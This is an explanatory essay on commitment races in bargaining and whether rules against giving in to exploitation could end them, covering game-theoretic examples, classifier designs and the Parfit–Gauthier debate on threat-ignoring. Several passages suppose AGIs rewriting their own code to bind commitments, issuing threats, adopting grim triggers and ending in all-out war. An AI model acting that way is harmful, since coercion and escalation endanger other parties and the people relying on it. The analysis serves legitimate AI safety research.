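# Rules against giving in: can pseudo-deontological constraints end commitment races in bargaining?

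## What is a commitment race, and why would a bargainer want a rule against giving in?

In a commitment race, each of several bargainers gains by binding itself to a demand before it learns what the others have bound themselves to. They therefore all commit sooner than is good for them as a group, and with less information than they could have had. If their demands turn out to be incompatible, nobody can back down, and everyone suffers from a conflict that nobody wanted. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, tried to state the problem in general form, though he traces discussion of it back to 2009. He had advanced AI systems in mind, but it is a general bargaining problem that arises between any parties able to bind themselves. One proposed remedy is for a bargainer to have a firm rule against giving in to exploitation, however bad the consequences of refusing.

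### Chicken and the division of ten units

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. The table gives one set of payoffs, with the first driver's number before the second's.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

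A party's best response is the action that gives it the most, taking the other party's action as given. A driver's best response is to go straight if the other driver swerves (1 rather than 0) and to swerve if the other driver goes straight (−1 rather than −10). Now suppose the first driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where the second driver can see. The second driver must now choose between −1 and −10, and so swerves. The first driver gets 1 because they gave up the option to swerve. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, neither can swerve and both get −10.

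Throwing out the wheel is a commitment, which means that the agent binds its future conduct in a way it will not or cannot undo, even when following through would hurt the agent. The commitment also has to be credible, so the other party must believe it, and must do so in time. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which no parent needs to believe. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine that really would go off, but it deters no one because the Soviets plan to announce it a few days later.

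The same structure appears when two parties, A and B, have 10 units to divide. Each demands a whole number of units. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each party receives what it demanded; otherwise both receive nothing. Suppose that A has bound itself to demand 8 and B knows this. B's best response is to demand 2, because demanding more would leave it with nothing and demanding less would give it fewer units than it could have had. In general, the best response to a demand of *x* is 10 − *x*, and A can work this out beforehand. Since B will take whatever remains, A does best by committing to 9 and leaving B one unit, which B still prefers to nothing. The result doesn't depend on what either party needs or deserves, or on how strong it is. Either party can get 9 units by binding itself to demand them, provided that the other knows this, is free to respond, and chooses its best response.

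If both commit to 9 without knowing that the other has done so, the demands add up to 18 and both get nothing. A party can still do better on average by running this risk. Suppose A cannot tell whether B has already bound itself. B is still free with probability *q*, in which case it will respond to whatever A does; otherwise it has already committed to 9. If A commits to 9, it gets 9 from a free B and nothing from a bound one, an average of 9*q*. If A waits, it gets the 1 unit that a bound B leaves over or, assuming that two uncommitted parties would split evenly, 5 from a free B. That averages 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. Committing is better whenever *q* is above one fifth, so A should commit even if it thinks B is three times as likely to be bound as free. B may hold the same beliefs about A, in which case both commit and 10 units go to waste, even though each party calculated correctly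 from its estimate of the other.

The usual terms for this gap are *ex ante* and *ex post*. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, calls a strategy optimal ex ante if it is best given the agent's uncertainty when choosing, and optimal ex post if it leaves the agent better off than the alternatives would have. Conflict is always wasteful ex post, because some deal would have left both sides better off. Very capable agents may still end up in conflict, because they have to choose ex ante.

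DiGiovanni, an AI safety researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that can lead to conflict. The first comes from private information, since a party may be bluffing about its chances in a fight and the other can't check. The second is uncertainty about what the opponent has committed to, which is unusual because the parties have a reason to keep it. A bargainer who waits to learn the other's demand loses the chance to influence that demand.

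### Why some agents race

Kokotajlo attributes the race to agents he calls consequentialists. A consequentialist in his sense chooses entirely by the expected consequences of its actions and gives no weight to how its present options came about. If somebody has arranged matters so that the agent would lose 10 by refusing and 1 by yielding, it compares those losses and ignores the malice behind the arrangement. His use of the word is narrower than the usual one in moral philosophy, where it refers to the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. He excludes the reading on which "obeying the moral law" is itself a consequence, since everyone would then be a consequentialist. He also concedes that the definition remains somewhat fuzzy.

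Agents like this are, in his words, both "bullies" and "cowards". They judge a threat by its expected consequences, like any other action, so they find it worth making whenever the victim might give in and will not retaliate. They also give in to credible threats, because doing so usually has better consequences than resisting. In ordinary life, concern for reputation restrains both tendencies. Even a pure consequentialist will not hand over lunch money to a schoolyard bully if doing so invites a year of further demands. This restraint fails when the stakes in the present case are high enough, or the effects on reputation small enough.

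He argues that repeating the game may not help either. His argument relies on the folk theorem from game theory. Roughly, many outcomes can be stable in an indefinitely repeated game if each player expects the others to punish anyone who deviates. A lopsided split can be one of these outcomes. The theorem therefore supports his claim that such a split can persist, but it does not show that whoever commits first will get it, or how often that would happen.

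In this argument, "first" refers to what Kokotajlo calls subjective time, the order in which an agent learns and decides things in its own reasoning. Suppose that on Monday B works out that A will bind itself on Friday to a demand of 9, and on Tuesday B resolves to ask for 1. B decided earlier by the calendar, but A has won the race, because B decided after learning of A's commitment and A decided without regard to B's. At each point in subjective time, a consequentialist gives way to whatever commitments it has learned of so far. This makes ignorance valuable. In a game of chicken, a blindfolded driver cannot respond to a missing steering wheel, so the other driver gains nothing by removing the wheel if he knows about the blindfold.

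Much of the danger arises because ignorance can be an advantage. An agent that keeps thinking about its opponents may discover a commitment that it will then give in to, so it has a reason to fix its own demand before it has thought very much. It also has a reason to learn more first. A consequentialist will weigh these reasons by its own interest, which favours committing earlier than would be best for everyone. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to let a pot of money grow or to end the game by taking the larger part of it. Both would gain by letting the pot grow for a long time, but each would like to stop one turn before the other does.

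The pressure to commit early is most extreme for agents that can rewrite themselves. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its earlier beliefs and does not choose again when it learns more. Becoming updateless is therefore like making many commitments at once, and consequentialists have strong incentives to do so as soon as possible. No real agent has worked out everything that follows from what it knows, so it must decide how long to study game theory, or the likely behaviour of other agents, before it fixes its policy. In acausal bargaining, parties who may never communicate predict one another's reasoning and act on those predictions. Others are in effect watching the agent think, and it cannot bluff. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first came across the idea, but he writes that he is now glad he had no way to actually commit to it.

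In his example of how this ends in disaster, two AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AI systems about as versatile as a human mind or more so) think briefly about commitment races, and each modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war, even though greed played no part.

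The two solutions are standard definitions of a fair deal. Nash's picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In a simple division of 10 units both give 5 and 5, but they differ in lopsided cases. Suppose one party can gain up to 5 while the other still gets its maximum of 10, and each further unit for the first reduces the second's gain by 2, so the first can get at most 10. Nash's solution is then 5 for the first party and 10 for the second, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is 6⅔ for each. If both parties have a rule against giving in, and each holds to the definition that happens to favour it, the first insists on 6⅔ and the second on 10. These demands are incompatible, and each party sees the other as the bully.

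### Would capable agents really do this, and do humans?

Kokotajlo argues that if the incentive is to commit early, agents will commit while they are less wise than they will later become. This is a reply to the objection that a capable agent would see the bad outcome coming, as even a casual reader can, and think of a better commitment. At the moment of commitment, the agent may be less wise than that reader in the relevant respects. Wiser agents might still make mistakes that nobody has anticipated.

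DiGiovanni replies that the problem can arise even between mature agents. Some bad commitments are oversights, as when an agent never considered a rival notion of fairness that it would have accepted on reflection. More careful or more conditional commitments can deal with these. But an agent may also refuse to let its demand depend on its opponent's because it correctly sees that doing so would weaken its bargaining position. Two highly competent agents who both do this are back in Chicken. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice, and each has reason to go straight to the extent that it expects the other to swerve. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he disputes that intelligence alone guarantees this.

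The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued, optimistically, that a superintelligence could resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other party until it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the more modest claim that if both sides do race and their demands overlap slightly, the proposal could keep the overlap from escalating into disaster.

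Another objection is that threats, submission to threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society today, so there is little reason to expect anything else from AI. *The Commitment Races problem* gives five reasons to worry anyway. First, an AGI could make drastic commitments just by altering its code, which humans cannot do at will. It could, for instance, adopt a "grim trigger", a policy of punishing a single offence for ever. Second, it could make its commitments credible more easily, especially where others can predict its reasoning. Third, some AGI bullies may be harder to retaliate against than any human. Fourth, reputation may restrain them less, partly because their threats can be more devastating and partly because an AGI may not believe that it lives among powerful agents who will exploit a show of weakness. Fifth, brutal threats and costly fights do occur among humans,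 especially under anarchy, so matching the human record would not be good enough.

These considerations are not established findings, and the one about credibility is weaker than it looks. DiGiovanni has remarked in another discussion that reading an AGI's source code does not by itself justify trust, because one must also verify that this code is what governs its behaviour. An AGI that can rewrite itself to keep a threat might also be able to rewrite itself again to drop it. Kokotajlo calls his claims "weakly held" and says he is not certain that the problem is a big one. He prioritises it because of the stakes, and suggests that solving bargaining might even matter more than giving AI systems the right values.

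### The proposed remedy

If the problem is that consequentialists give in, an obvious step is to build or become an agent that does not. The proposal is to add a constraint to an agent that maximises expected value, so that it refuses to give in to exploitation however bad the consequences in the case at hand. Exploitation here means an outcome in which another party gains by having pressed or threatened the agent. The constraint resembles those of deontological ethics, in which duties hold even when breaking them would produce better results. It is *pseudo*-deontological because the agent adopts the rule expecting to benefit from having it, then follows it as if it were a duty, and need not think that yielding is wrong.

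Such a rule can prevent exploitation without preventing harm or ending the race. Suppose B's rule is to refuse any division of the 10 units that leaves it with less than 5. If A learns of the rule before settling on a demand, and chooses its best response, A asks for 5 because asking for 9 would get it nothing. The rule then protects B from both exploitation and harm. If A has already bound itself to demanding 9, B refuses and both get nothing. B has escaped exploitation, because A gained nothing by pressing, but B is 1 unit worse off than if it had yielded. The race also continues, because B's rule can influence A's demand only if A learns of the rule before fixing that demand. B therefore still has a reason to adopt the rule early, and A still has a reason to bind itself before finding out about it.

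## How would such a rule be built, and what would it count as exploitation?

A rule to refuse anything under 5 units out of 10 is easy to write, because the example has one good to divide and an obvious halfway point. But an agent that deals with prices, lawsuits and alliances has to recognise exploitation in situations nobody listed in advance. Kokotajlo later sketched two designs for such an agent and called both naive. Each starts from an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, which averages the values of each action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average.

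### A filter or a penalty

In the filter design, the agent has a classifier, a component that takes in a description of a situation and returns an estimate of how likely it is to belong to some category. Here the category is "me being exploited". Whenever the agent considers an action, it imagines what would follow, runs the classifier on the imagined situation, and drops the action if the estimate is too high. It then takes the best of the remaining actions. Let EU(*a*) be the expected utility of action *a*, P(*a*) the classifier's probability that taking *a* would amount to being exploited, and *t* the threshold:

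> choose *a* to maximise EU(*a*), subject to P(*a*) < *t*

The penalty design drops nothing. It treats exploitation as a terrible outcome and subtracts a very large number *K*, multiplied by the probability of exploitation:

> choose *a* to maximise EU(*a*) − *K* × P(*a*)

Kokotajlo suspected that the two might be equivalent but left the question open. They are equivalent if the classifier is always certain, *K* exceeds anything the agent could gain, and at least one action is free of exploitation. They can differ when the classifier is unsure. In the following choice, the threshold is 5% and the penalty is 1,000.

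| Option | Expected utility | Probability of exploitation | Filter | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline both deals | 5 | 0% | allowed | 5 |
| Small deal | 6 | 4% | allowed | −34 |
| Large deal | 100 | 6% | ruled out | 40 |

The filter agent takes the small deal and the penalty agent takes the large one. No value of the penalty *K* would make the penalty agent choose the small deal, because *K* would have to be below 25 for it to prefer the small deal to declining, and above 4,700 for it to prefer the small deal to the large one.

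The disagreement matters because the original proposal was for an agent that refuses exploitation no matter how bad the consequences. The filter agent does this, at least when the classifier is confident. The penalty agent yields if refusing would be bad enough. If somebody threatens it with a loss of 1,100 unless it hands over 50, refusing scores −1,100 and yielding scores −1,050, so it yields. It may also give in once, taking a penalty of 1,000, to avoid being exploited twice later, whereas a filter that screens only the current action would block this.

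If the penalty is infinite, any chance of exploitation, however remote, outweighs everything else the agent cares about. A stranger could claim to have set a trap for the agent and offer to remove it for a fee. If the claim raised the probability of exploitation even slightly, the agent would pay any amount, unless its classifier marked the fee itself as exploitation. A filter with a threshold of zero would rule out every action, since no action is certain to be safe. Somebody therefore has to choose a finite penalty or a threshold above zero, and the agent's conduct will depend heavily on that choice. D'Alessandro, discussing AI systems that follow deontological rules, argues that the wording of a rule determines only part of what such a system does. The rest depends on how its designers define the concepts in the rule, weigh violations of different sizes and handle risk. Because there are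 so many of these choices, he expects strange and unforeseen behaviour.

### What the classifier compares a demand with

Both formulas need a value for P(*a*), which requires a definition of exploitation that a classifier could apply. On the definition used so far, an agent is exploited only if another party gains by having pressed or threatened it. Kokotajlo illustrates the gain condition with a rock, which nobody can exploit. Kiener, in *Coercion*, reports that most philosophers similarly treat "coerce" as a verb of success, so a robber whose victim refuses to pay has not coerced anyone. Refusing a threat therefore never counts as being exploited by it, and a filter agent that understands its situation always has at least one permitted action.

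The part about pressure is harder because it depends on a comparison. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than some baseline if they do not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off than it if they do. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article shaped the modern debate, distinguished two possible baselines: the normal course of events and the morally required one. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick's solution was to use whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the morally required one, so the owner is making a threat.

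Each of these baselines would give the classifier a weakness. If it compares a demand with what usually happens, an opponent can first make harm routine and then demand concessions for stopping. If it compares the demand with what the other party ought to do, it needs a theory of what people owe one another, on which two bargainers may disagree. Nozick's appeal to the recipient's preference works well in the slave example, but an agent that always picks the baseline it likes best will classify nearly every disappointing deal as exploitation.

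Another possible baseline is how the agent would have fared if the other party had not been there. The slave owner's proposal is then a threat, because the slave would suffer no beatings without the owner, and the shopkeeper's price is an offer, because the customer would have no goods to buy without the shopkeeper. This matches how philosophers usually treat a tough offer. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* gives the example of someone who owns a first edition of *On Liberty* and can ask a high price from a person who desperately wants it, which only superficially resembles coercion. The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) attributes a related point to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but has only made them a poorer offer.

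These verdicts make sense for booksellers, but the same test would defeat the rule's purpose in bargaining. Suppose A demands 9 of the 10 units. B gets 1 unit if it accepts, and without A it would have had nothing to divide. A classifier that uses this baseline would therefore label the demand an offer and allow it, even though demands like this drive commitment races. To catch the demand, the classifier has to compare B's 1 unit with a fair share, so it needs a theory of fair division. The two AGIs that went to war over rival definitions of a fair deal could therefore still do so, even if both had classifiers that worked as designed.

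Kokotajlo suggests learning from history how various ideas of fairness fared when people from different cultures had to deal with one another. This might narrow the range of reasonable baselines, but human norms also conflict. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a board game in which a friend announced, roughly, that he was committed to making Kokotajlo lose if Kokotajlo made a certain move. Among the rationalist gamers Kokotajlo knew, this was normal and fun, but he suspected that most people elsewhere would call it unsportsmanlike, or even bullying. A classifier trained on one group's judgements would get the other group's judgements wrong.

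### Threats, warnings and some awkward cases

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished warnings from threats in a way that needs no theory of fairness. Suppose I say that I will do X unless you do Y. This is a warning if doing X would be worse for you but not for me, and a threat if it would be worse for both of us. The distinction suits a bargaining agent because it depends on incentives. A party that would do X anyway for its own benefit is not doing it to influence you, but a party that would hurt itself by doing X has little reason to mention it except to influence you.

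Parfit's test often gives a different answer from the baseline that removes the other party. In the table, a book is worth 50 to its owner and 500 to a buyer, who has offered 100. The television case comes from *Notes to Coercion* (Anderson 2023), which discusses a theory that would count it as coercion.

| Proposal | Would carrying it out cost the speaker? | Would it leave the other party worse off than if the speaker were absent? |
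|---|---|---|
| The owner will keep the book unless the buyer pays 400 | Yes, he forgoes a profitable sale: threat | No: offer |
| Smith will go on watching television, which Jones dislikes, unless Jones pays him | No, he enjoys it: warning | Yes: threat |
| The state will imprison people who don't pay their taxes | Yes, prisons are expensive: threat | It depends on what the state provides |
| A kidnapper will kill a hostage unless the family pays | Usually, since he gets no money and commits a worse crime: threat | Yes: threat |

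Applied to tough offers, Parfit's test correctly counts the demand for 9 units as a threat, since A would lose by walking away from anything less. But it also counts ordinary haggling as a threat, and it depends on facts that the agent may not know. Suppose A says that it will walk away unless it gets 8, and B offers 5. If A has nowhere else to go, walking away loses it 5, so A has made a threat. If another partner would give A 7, walking away is better for A than accepting 5, so A has only given a warning. A uses the same words in both cases, so B may mistake a warning for a threat. If B then insists on 5, A leaves with 7 and B gets nothing, when it could have had up to 3. An opponent that understands this will claim to have another partner when it has none, so that its threat looks like a warning.

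A party that can bind itself has an even better way around the test. Suppose A deposits 20 units with a third party and loses them if it ever accepts less than 8. Accepting 5 would now leave A with −15, so it is better off walking away. By Parfit's test, A's threat has become a warning. A classifier that considers only present incentives will pass it. To catch it, the classifier has to consider how A came to have those incentives, which is the kind of history that consequentialists in Kokotajlo's sense ignore. Kiener reports that the philosopher David Zimmerman makes a similar point about offers. Offering someone a badly paid job can be coercive if the person offering it is also preventing them from finding work elsewhere.

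Warnings about harm from another source seem easier to classify, since someone who reports an approaching storm did not cause it. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, argues that even a bluff, if credible, is likely to be more wrong than a false warning about such harm, and wrong in a different way. But a bargaining agent can find it hard to tell threats from warnings, because an opponent can set up a machine or hire an agent to do the damage, then truthfully report that the damage will happen and that the opponent can no longer prevent it.

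Taxes fit the definition of exploitation almost perfectly, since the state threatens people with prison and gains revenue because they pay. Kokotajlo has called taxation a much more benign version of kidnapping for ransom. Kiener describes a long dispute among philosophers about such cases. On moralised views, only illegitimate proposals coerce, so an employer who says "do your job or I will fire you" is not coercing anyone, but one who threatens to fire an employee for refusing sex is. On non-moralised views, even a police officer who lawfully orders someone to drop a gun or be shot is coercing them. A filter agent with a non-moralised classifier would therefore go to prison rather than pay taxes.

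A partial remedy is to ask whether the agent would have agreed beforehand to an arrangement that covers everyone, including the agent. Anderson gives two reasons why people might support a coercive law that binds them too: a workable criminal law has to be general, and being subject to it reassures those they deal with. Suppose ten parties each pay 1 for a road that is worth 3 to each of them. Everyone gains 2, although each would prefer to be the only one who doesn't pay. A protection racket fails this test because its victims would be better off without it. But the test doesn't determine how to share the cost of the road. A tax of 0.8 on nine parties and 2.8 on the tenth also raises 10, and the tenth still gains 0.2, so the classifier again needs a theory of fair shares.

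Blackmail is a problem for moral baselines in particular. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to report another person's crimes to the police unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting a crime is legitimate, so the threatened act does not make the victim worse off than morality requires. Some moralised views therefore add that a proposal is illegitimate if the threatened act has no proper connection to the demand, and a classifier would need a similar rule.

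Ransom demands are easy to classify because they count as exploitation under every baseline, but refusing them is hard. Kokotajlo thinks that most people would probably pay to free someone they love, and that kidnapping stays rare because governments suppress it. Parfit described a "threat-ignorer", who refuses even when refusal will be disastrous, but whether that is rational is a separate question from whether the demand was classified correctly. An agent unwilling to accept the disaster might look for a loophole, such as paying a negotiator who then pays the kidnapper. The negotiator threatens nobody, so the classifier has to cover payments that reach the kidnapper indirectly.

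### Getting past the classifier

An opponent will look for concessions that should count as exploitation but that the classifier lets through. Machine-learning researchers call inputs designed to fool a classifier adversarial examples. In the division of 10 units, A could propose an even split and then charge B a "service fee" of 3, or it could spread its demand over a hundred small deals, each only slightly lopsided. Kokotajlo says that everything depends on how good the classifier is relative to the opponents the agent is likely to meet. He thinks making it good enough might not be hard, but he gives no test or estimate to support this.

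He gives two answers about opponents that are much more intelligent than the agent, or that can simulate it in detail and test millions of offers on the copy. One is that the agent is probably doomed against them anyway, so a weakness there is acceptable. This lowers the standard the classifier has to meet without making the agent safer, and it is less reassuring if such opponents are the ones the agent most needs protection from.

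His other, more constructive answer is that the classifier can treat the search itself as a sign of exploitation. If an opponent has used a simulation of the agent to find a deal that takes a lot from it and still passes the classifier, the classifier can mark that deal as exploitation whatever its terms, along with anything that vaguely resembles it. The agent would then be vulnerable only to simulations it did not know about. But an opponent has good reason to hide the simulation, and the terms of a deal may not reveal how it was found. Honest negotiators also try to predict what the other side will accept, so a rule broad enough to catch hidden searches may also catch ordinary preparation.

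Kokotajlo recognises this kind of loss when he asks whether the classifier would be wasteful or clumsy. Suppose 10 of every 200 offers are exploitative, and the classifier catches 9 of them but wrongly marks a tenth of the other 190. Of the 28 offers it marks, 19 are fair. If each fair deal was worth 5 units to the agent, it loses 95 units by refusing these 19. Raising the threshold would save some of these deals but let more disguised demands through. Refusing doubtful offers only some of the time could also reduce the loss, if the agent still refused often enough that nobody profited from making unfair demands.

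Such losses do not show that the rule is a mistake. The 2023 discussion *What money-pumps exist, if any, for deontologists?* asked whether someone could use an agent's constraint to drain its money through a series of trades. One reply observed that a constraint will lower the agent's utility whenever it changes the agent's choice, and that anyone who imposes one should expect this. For a rule against exploitation, the benefit would come mainly from demands that opponents never make because they expect a refusal. Counting only the lost deals will therefore underrate the rule, but nobody knows how large the benefit would be among real AI systems.

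### A classifier that can learn

A fixed classifier keeps its designers' mistakes. If it counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, it will go on doing so after the agent has met reasonable parties who use another standard. Kokotajlo therefore suggests treating the classifier like a constitution read as a living document. The agent could revise the classifier through moral and philosophical reasoning, but it would also apply the classifier to that reasoning, so that nobody could exploit the agent by first talking it into a worse definition. He has also suggested that the agent should be neither a bully nor a coward in this reasoning. It would reason about universal principles and about Schelling points, the options that people converge on without communicating because they stand out. It would not ask which definition leads to the best expected outcome given its current beliefs,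 since an agent that asks this can be frightened into a convenient answer.

The check on revisions has a circularity that Kokotajlo does not resolve. If the current classifier fails to recognise some form of exploitation, it may also fail to flag an argument for permitting it. An overly sensitive classifier could be just as hard to correct, because it may flag every proposal to relax it as attempted exploitation. Revision therefore works best when the existing classifier is already roughly right.

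Kokotajlo's remaining suggestion is for the agent to limit what it lets itself learn, which he calls infohazard management. An infohazard is information that can do harm simply by being known. The aim is to let the agent think for longer without discovering commitments that it would then give in to. It would keep thinking about most things but postpone detailed thought about what hostile agents might commit to. It could use the time to study cooperation and look for bargaining strategies with good properties, or leave the choice of strategy to a wiser successor.

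This is harder than avoiding a single topic, because the agent has to recognise a dangerous line of thought before following it far enough to learn the answer. That calls for another classifier. The agent may already be able to work out from ordinary game theory what a typical hostile agent would demand. The suggestion also conflicts with the rest of the design, because a classifier for exploitation has to learn from examples of exploitation. The agent could perhaps study old cases and general types of threat while avoiding predictions about the particular parties it will face, but knowing the types may be enough to predict how those parties will behave. Kokotajlo suggests only that things perhaps mostly work out if the agents are smart enough to take this precaution before they stumble across too much information about each other.

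## Is it rational to keep the rule when refusal will be disastrous?

Suppose the classifier correctly identifies a demand as exploitation, but refusing it will cost the agent everything it has. Adopting a rule against giving in may have been a good idea, but it is less clear that obeying it now is. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly using examples about burglars, farmers and nuclear war. Many accept that it can be rational to become an agent who refuses, but they disagree about whether the refusal itself is rational when it brings disaster.

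### A rational rule and an irrational act

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, raises the question while examining the Self-interest Theory, which holds that it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you. He imagines people who are transparent (unable to deceive one another) and who never knowingly act against their own interests. One of them then becomes a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, even at great cost to himself. The others believe his threats and give in, because the threatened outcome would be worse for them. He might use this power only to protect himself, but he could also demand the largest share of whatever the group produces together, or threaten to destroy everyone, himself included, unless the others become his slaves.

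Parfit's answer is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats, even when he knows that this will be worse for him. A threat-fulfiller would not threaten someone he knows to be a threat-ignorer, because the threat would fail and he would then carry it out at his own expense. The threat-ignorer is a simple version of an agent with a pseudo-deontological constraint, and he benefits from the rule because others know he follows it.

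In Parfit's example My Slavery, two people share a desert island. One is a threat-fulfiller with a bomb that could blow up the island, and he forces the other to work for him by regularly threatening to set it off. Killing him would not help, because the bomb explodes unless he keeps dialling a secret number. The slave can escape by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer. This change is rational because it will almost certainly free him, with only a small risk that the bomb's owner will make a new threat anyway. The plan also relies on the owner's mistake of not threatening beforehand to ignore any such change.

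In the sequel, How I End My Slavery, the small risk comes true. The bomb's owner forgets for a moment that the other islander has changed, and repeats his usual threat to get a coconut that the islander has just picked. The islander knows that the owner will carry out the threat, but refuses anyway, and both die. Parfit holds that this refusal is irrational, because it is disastrous for the islander and better for no one. He does not call the islander an irrational person, since the islander acted on a belief that it had been rational to acquire. He calls such cases "rational irrationality".

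Parfit rejects the principle that if it is rational for someone to make himself believe that it is rational to act in some way, then it is rational for him to act in that way. The principle concerns beliefs because Parfit assumes, for the sake of argument, that people could become threat-ignorers only by coming to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. They would have good reason to acquire this belief, perhaps with a hypnotist's help, but the benefits of holding it are not evidence that it is true.

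Another of Parfit's examples separates the rule from the act even more sharply. A burglar threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe and hands over the gold. Complying is dangerous because the burglar may kill the witnesses, and so is refusing, because he may kill a child to show that he is serious. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and he begs the burglar to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the burglar can only flee. Parfit argues that taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory, but that what the man does under its influence can still be very irrational.

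### Gauthier's defence of acting on the rule

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises the main argument of Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*. It is rational, on this argument, to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because others will then cooperate with you. Once you have the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier calls someone with this disposition a constrained maximiser.

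Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, explains the reasoning with two farmers. One has crops that will be ready next week, and his neighbour's will be ready a week later. Both would do better if they helped each other harvest. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he has nothing to gain by returning the favour. If he judges each act by its consequences from then on, he will not return it. The neighbour can see this and refuses to help, so the farmer's way of deliberating leaves him worse off. Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by all the effects of using it, including the options it opens up. By this standard, it is rational for the farmer to deliberate in a way that lets him sincerely promise help, because he does better as a result, and it is therefore rational for him to keep the promise.

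Gauthier applies the same reasoning to a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A rich scholar who is good at detecting intentions will pay someone a million dollars at midnight if that person then intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin causes a day of misery but no lasting harm. By morning the scholar has already paid or not paid, so Kavka and many others think drinking it could not be rational. But a person who knows this in advance cannot form the intention, and so does not get the million. Gauthier points out that it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube timed to deliver the toxin, if this would convince the scholar. Deciding to drink the toxin and then drinking it achieves the same thing with less discomfort, so he considers that rational too.

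In both examples, the person who keeps the commitment ends up better off than if they had never made it. The islander who dies over a coconut does not end up better off, so these examples are not enough to justify the refusal. Nuclear deterrence is a closer parallel, because carrying out a threat after it has failed also leaves everyone worse off.

### When deterrence fails

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes what he calls a special deterrent situation, in which an agent probably has to intend to retaliate against innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack. The intention would very likely prevent the attack, and a utilitarian calculation strongly favours having it. Yet if the attack came anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. David Lewis states the paradox in *Devil's Bargains* (1984): it may be right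 to form the intention and wrong to fulfil it. A good leader who sees that retaliation would be wrong may also have to become a worse person to protect the country, because someone who is certain that they would never retaliate cannot sincerely intend to do so.

One could resolve the conflict by saying either that the intention to retaliate was wrong or that retaliating would be right. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, reports that Kavka and Lewis did neither, because they regarded making a threat and carrying it out as separate questions. Dworkin sides with Gauthier, who held that if making a threat is rational, carrying it out needs no further justification. The moral objection is weaker for a bargainer who refuses to be exploited, since most of the harm may fall on the bargainer and not on innocent people, but the question of whether it is rational to follow through is the same.

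Gauthier argued that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies that the policy requires only the intention to retaliate. If deterrence works, nobody retaliates, and if it fails, retaliating will not make it succeed. Acts that result from a useful disposition can be unwelcome side effects, which one can accept without thinking them sensible.

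By 1994 Gauthier had partly changed his mind. Somebody who makes a threat expects it to be their best option, and learns that it was not when the threat fails. The farmer makes no such discovery when his neighbour helps him, because his promise got him the help he wanted. Gauthier still thought that carrying out a failed threat could be rational as part of a wider policy. A firm might retaliate at a loss against a competitor's price cuts if its policy of retaliation had saved it more than this loss. But he ruled out "apocalyptic" threats, where failure would do the threatener more harm than the whole policy could do good.

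The same test can be used on refusals. Suppose an agent without a rule expects to face ten demands and lose 4 units to each, 40 in total. With a rule that everyone knows about, it expects no demands, except for a 1% chance that somebody makes one by mistake. The mistake then happens. The agent would lose 4 units by yielding, but by refusing it would lose 30 in a mild version and 1,000 in a disastrous one. The rule was worth adopting in both versions, since even in the disastrous one the expected loss was only 10 units.

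| View | What it compares | Refusal costs 30 | Refusal costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit | The cost of refusing now with the 4 lost by yielding | Yield | Yield |
| Gauthier in 1994 | The total cost with the rule, including this refusal, with the 40 lost without it | Refuse | Yield |
| Gauthier earlier | The cost expected from the rule beforehand with the 40 expected without it | Refuse | Refuse |

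Parfit attacks the intermediate view by changing the coconut story. Suppose the islander would have died long ago without the disposition to ignore threats. The disposition has been beneficial overall, so by Gauthier's revised test the islander should still refuse and be blown up. Parfit asks why a past benefit should matter now. He adds that a rescue party has just landed, so handing over the coconut will soon lead to freedom. It would now be rational for the islander to get rid of the disposition if possible, and Parfit sees no reason why acting on it should remain rational.

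Gauthier could say instead that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it still benefits the agent. The islander could then rationally hand over the coconut. But once the neighbour has brought in the first farmer's crops, the farmer no longer benefits from being trustworthy either, so the same condition would excuse him for breaking his promise. Parfit's objection works because Gauthier cannot easily excuse the islander without also excusing the farmer.

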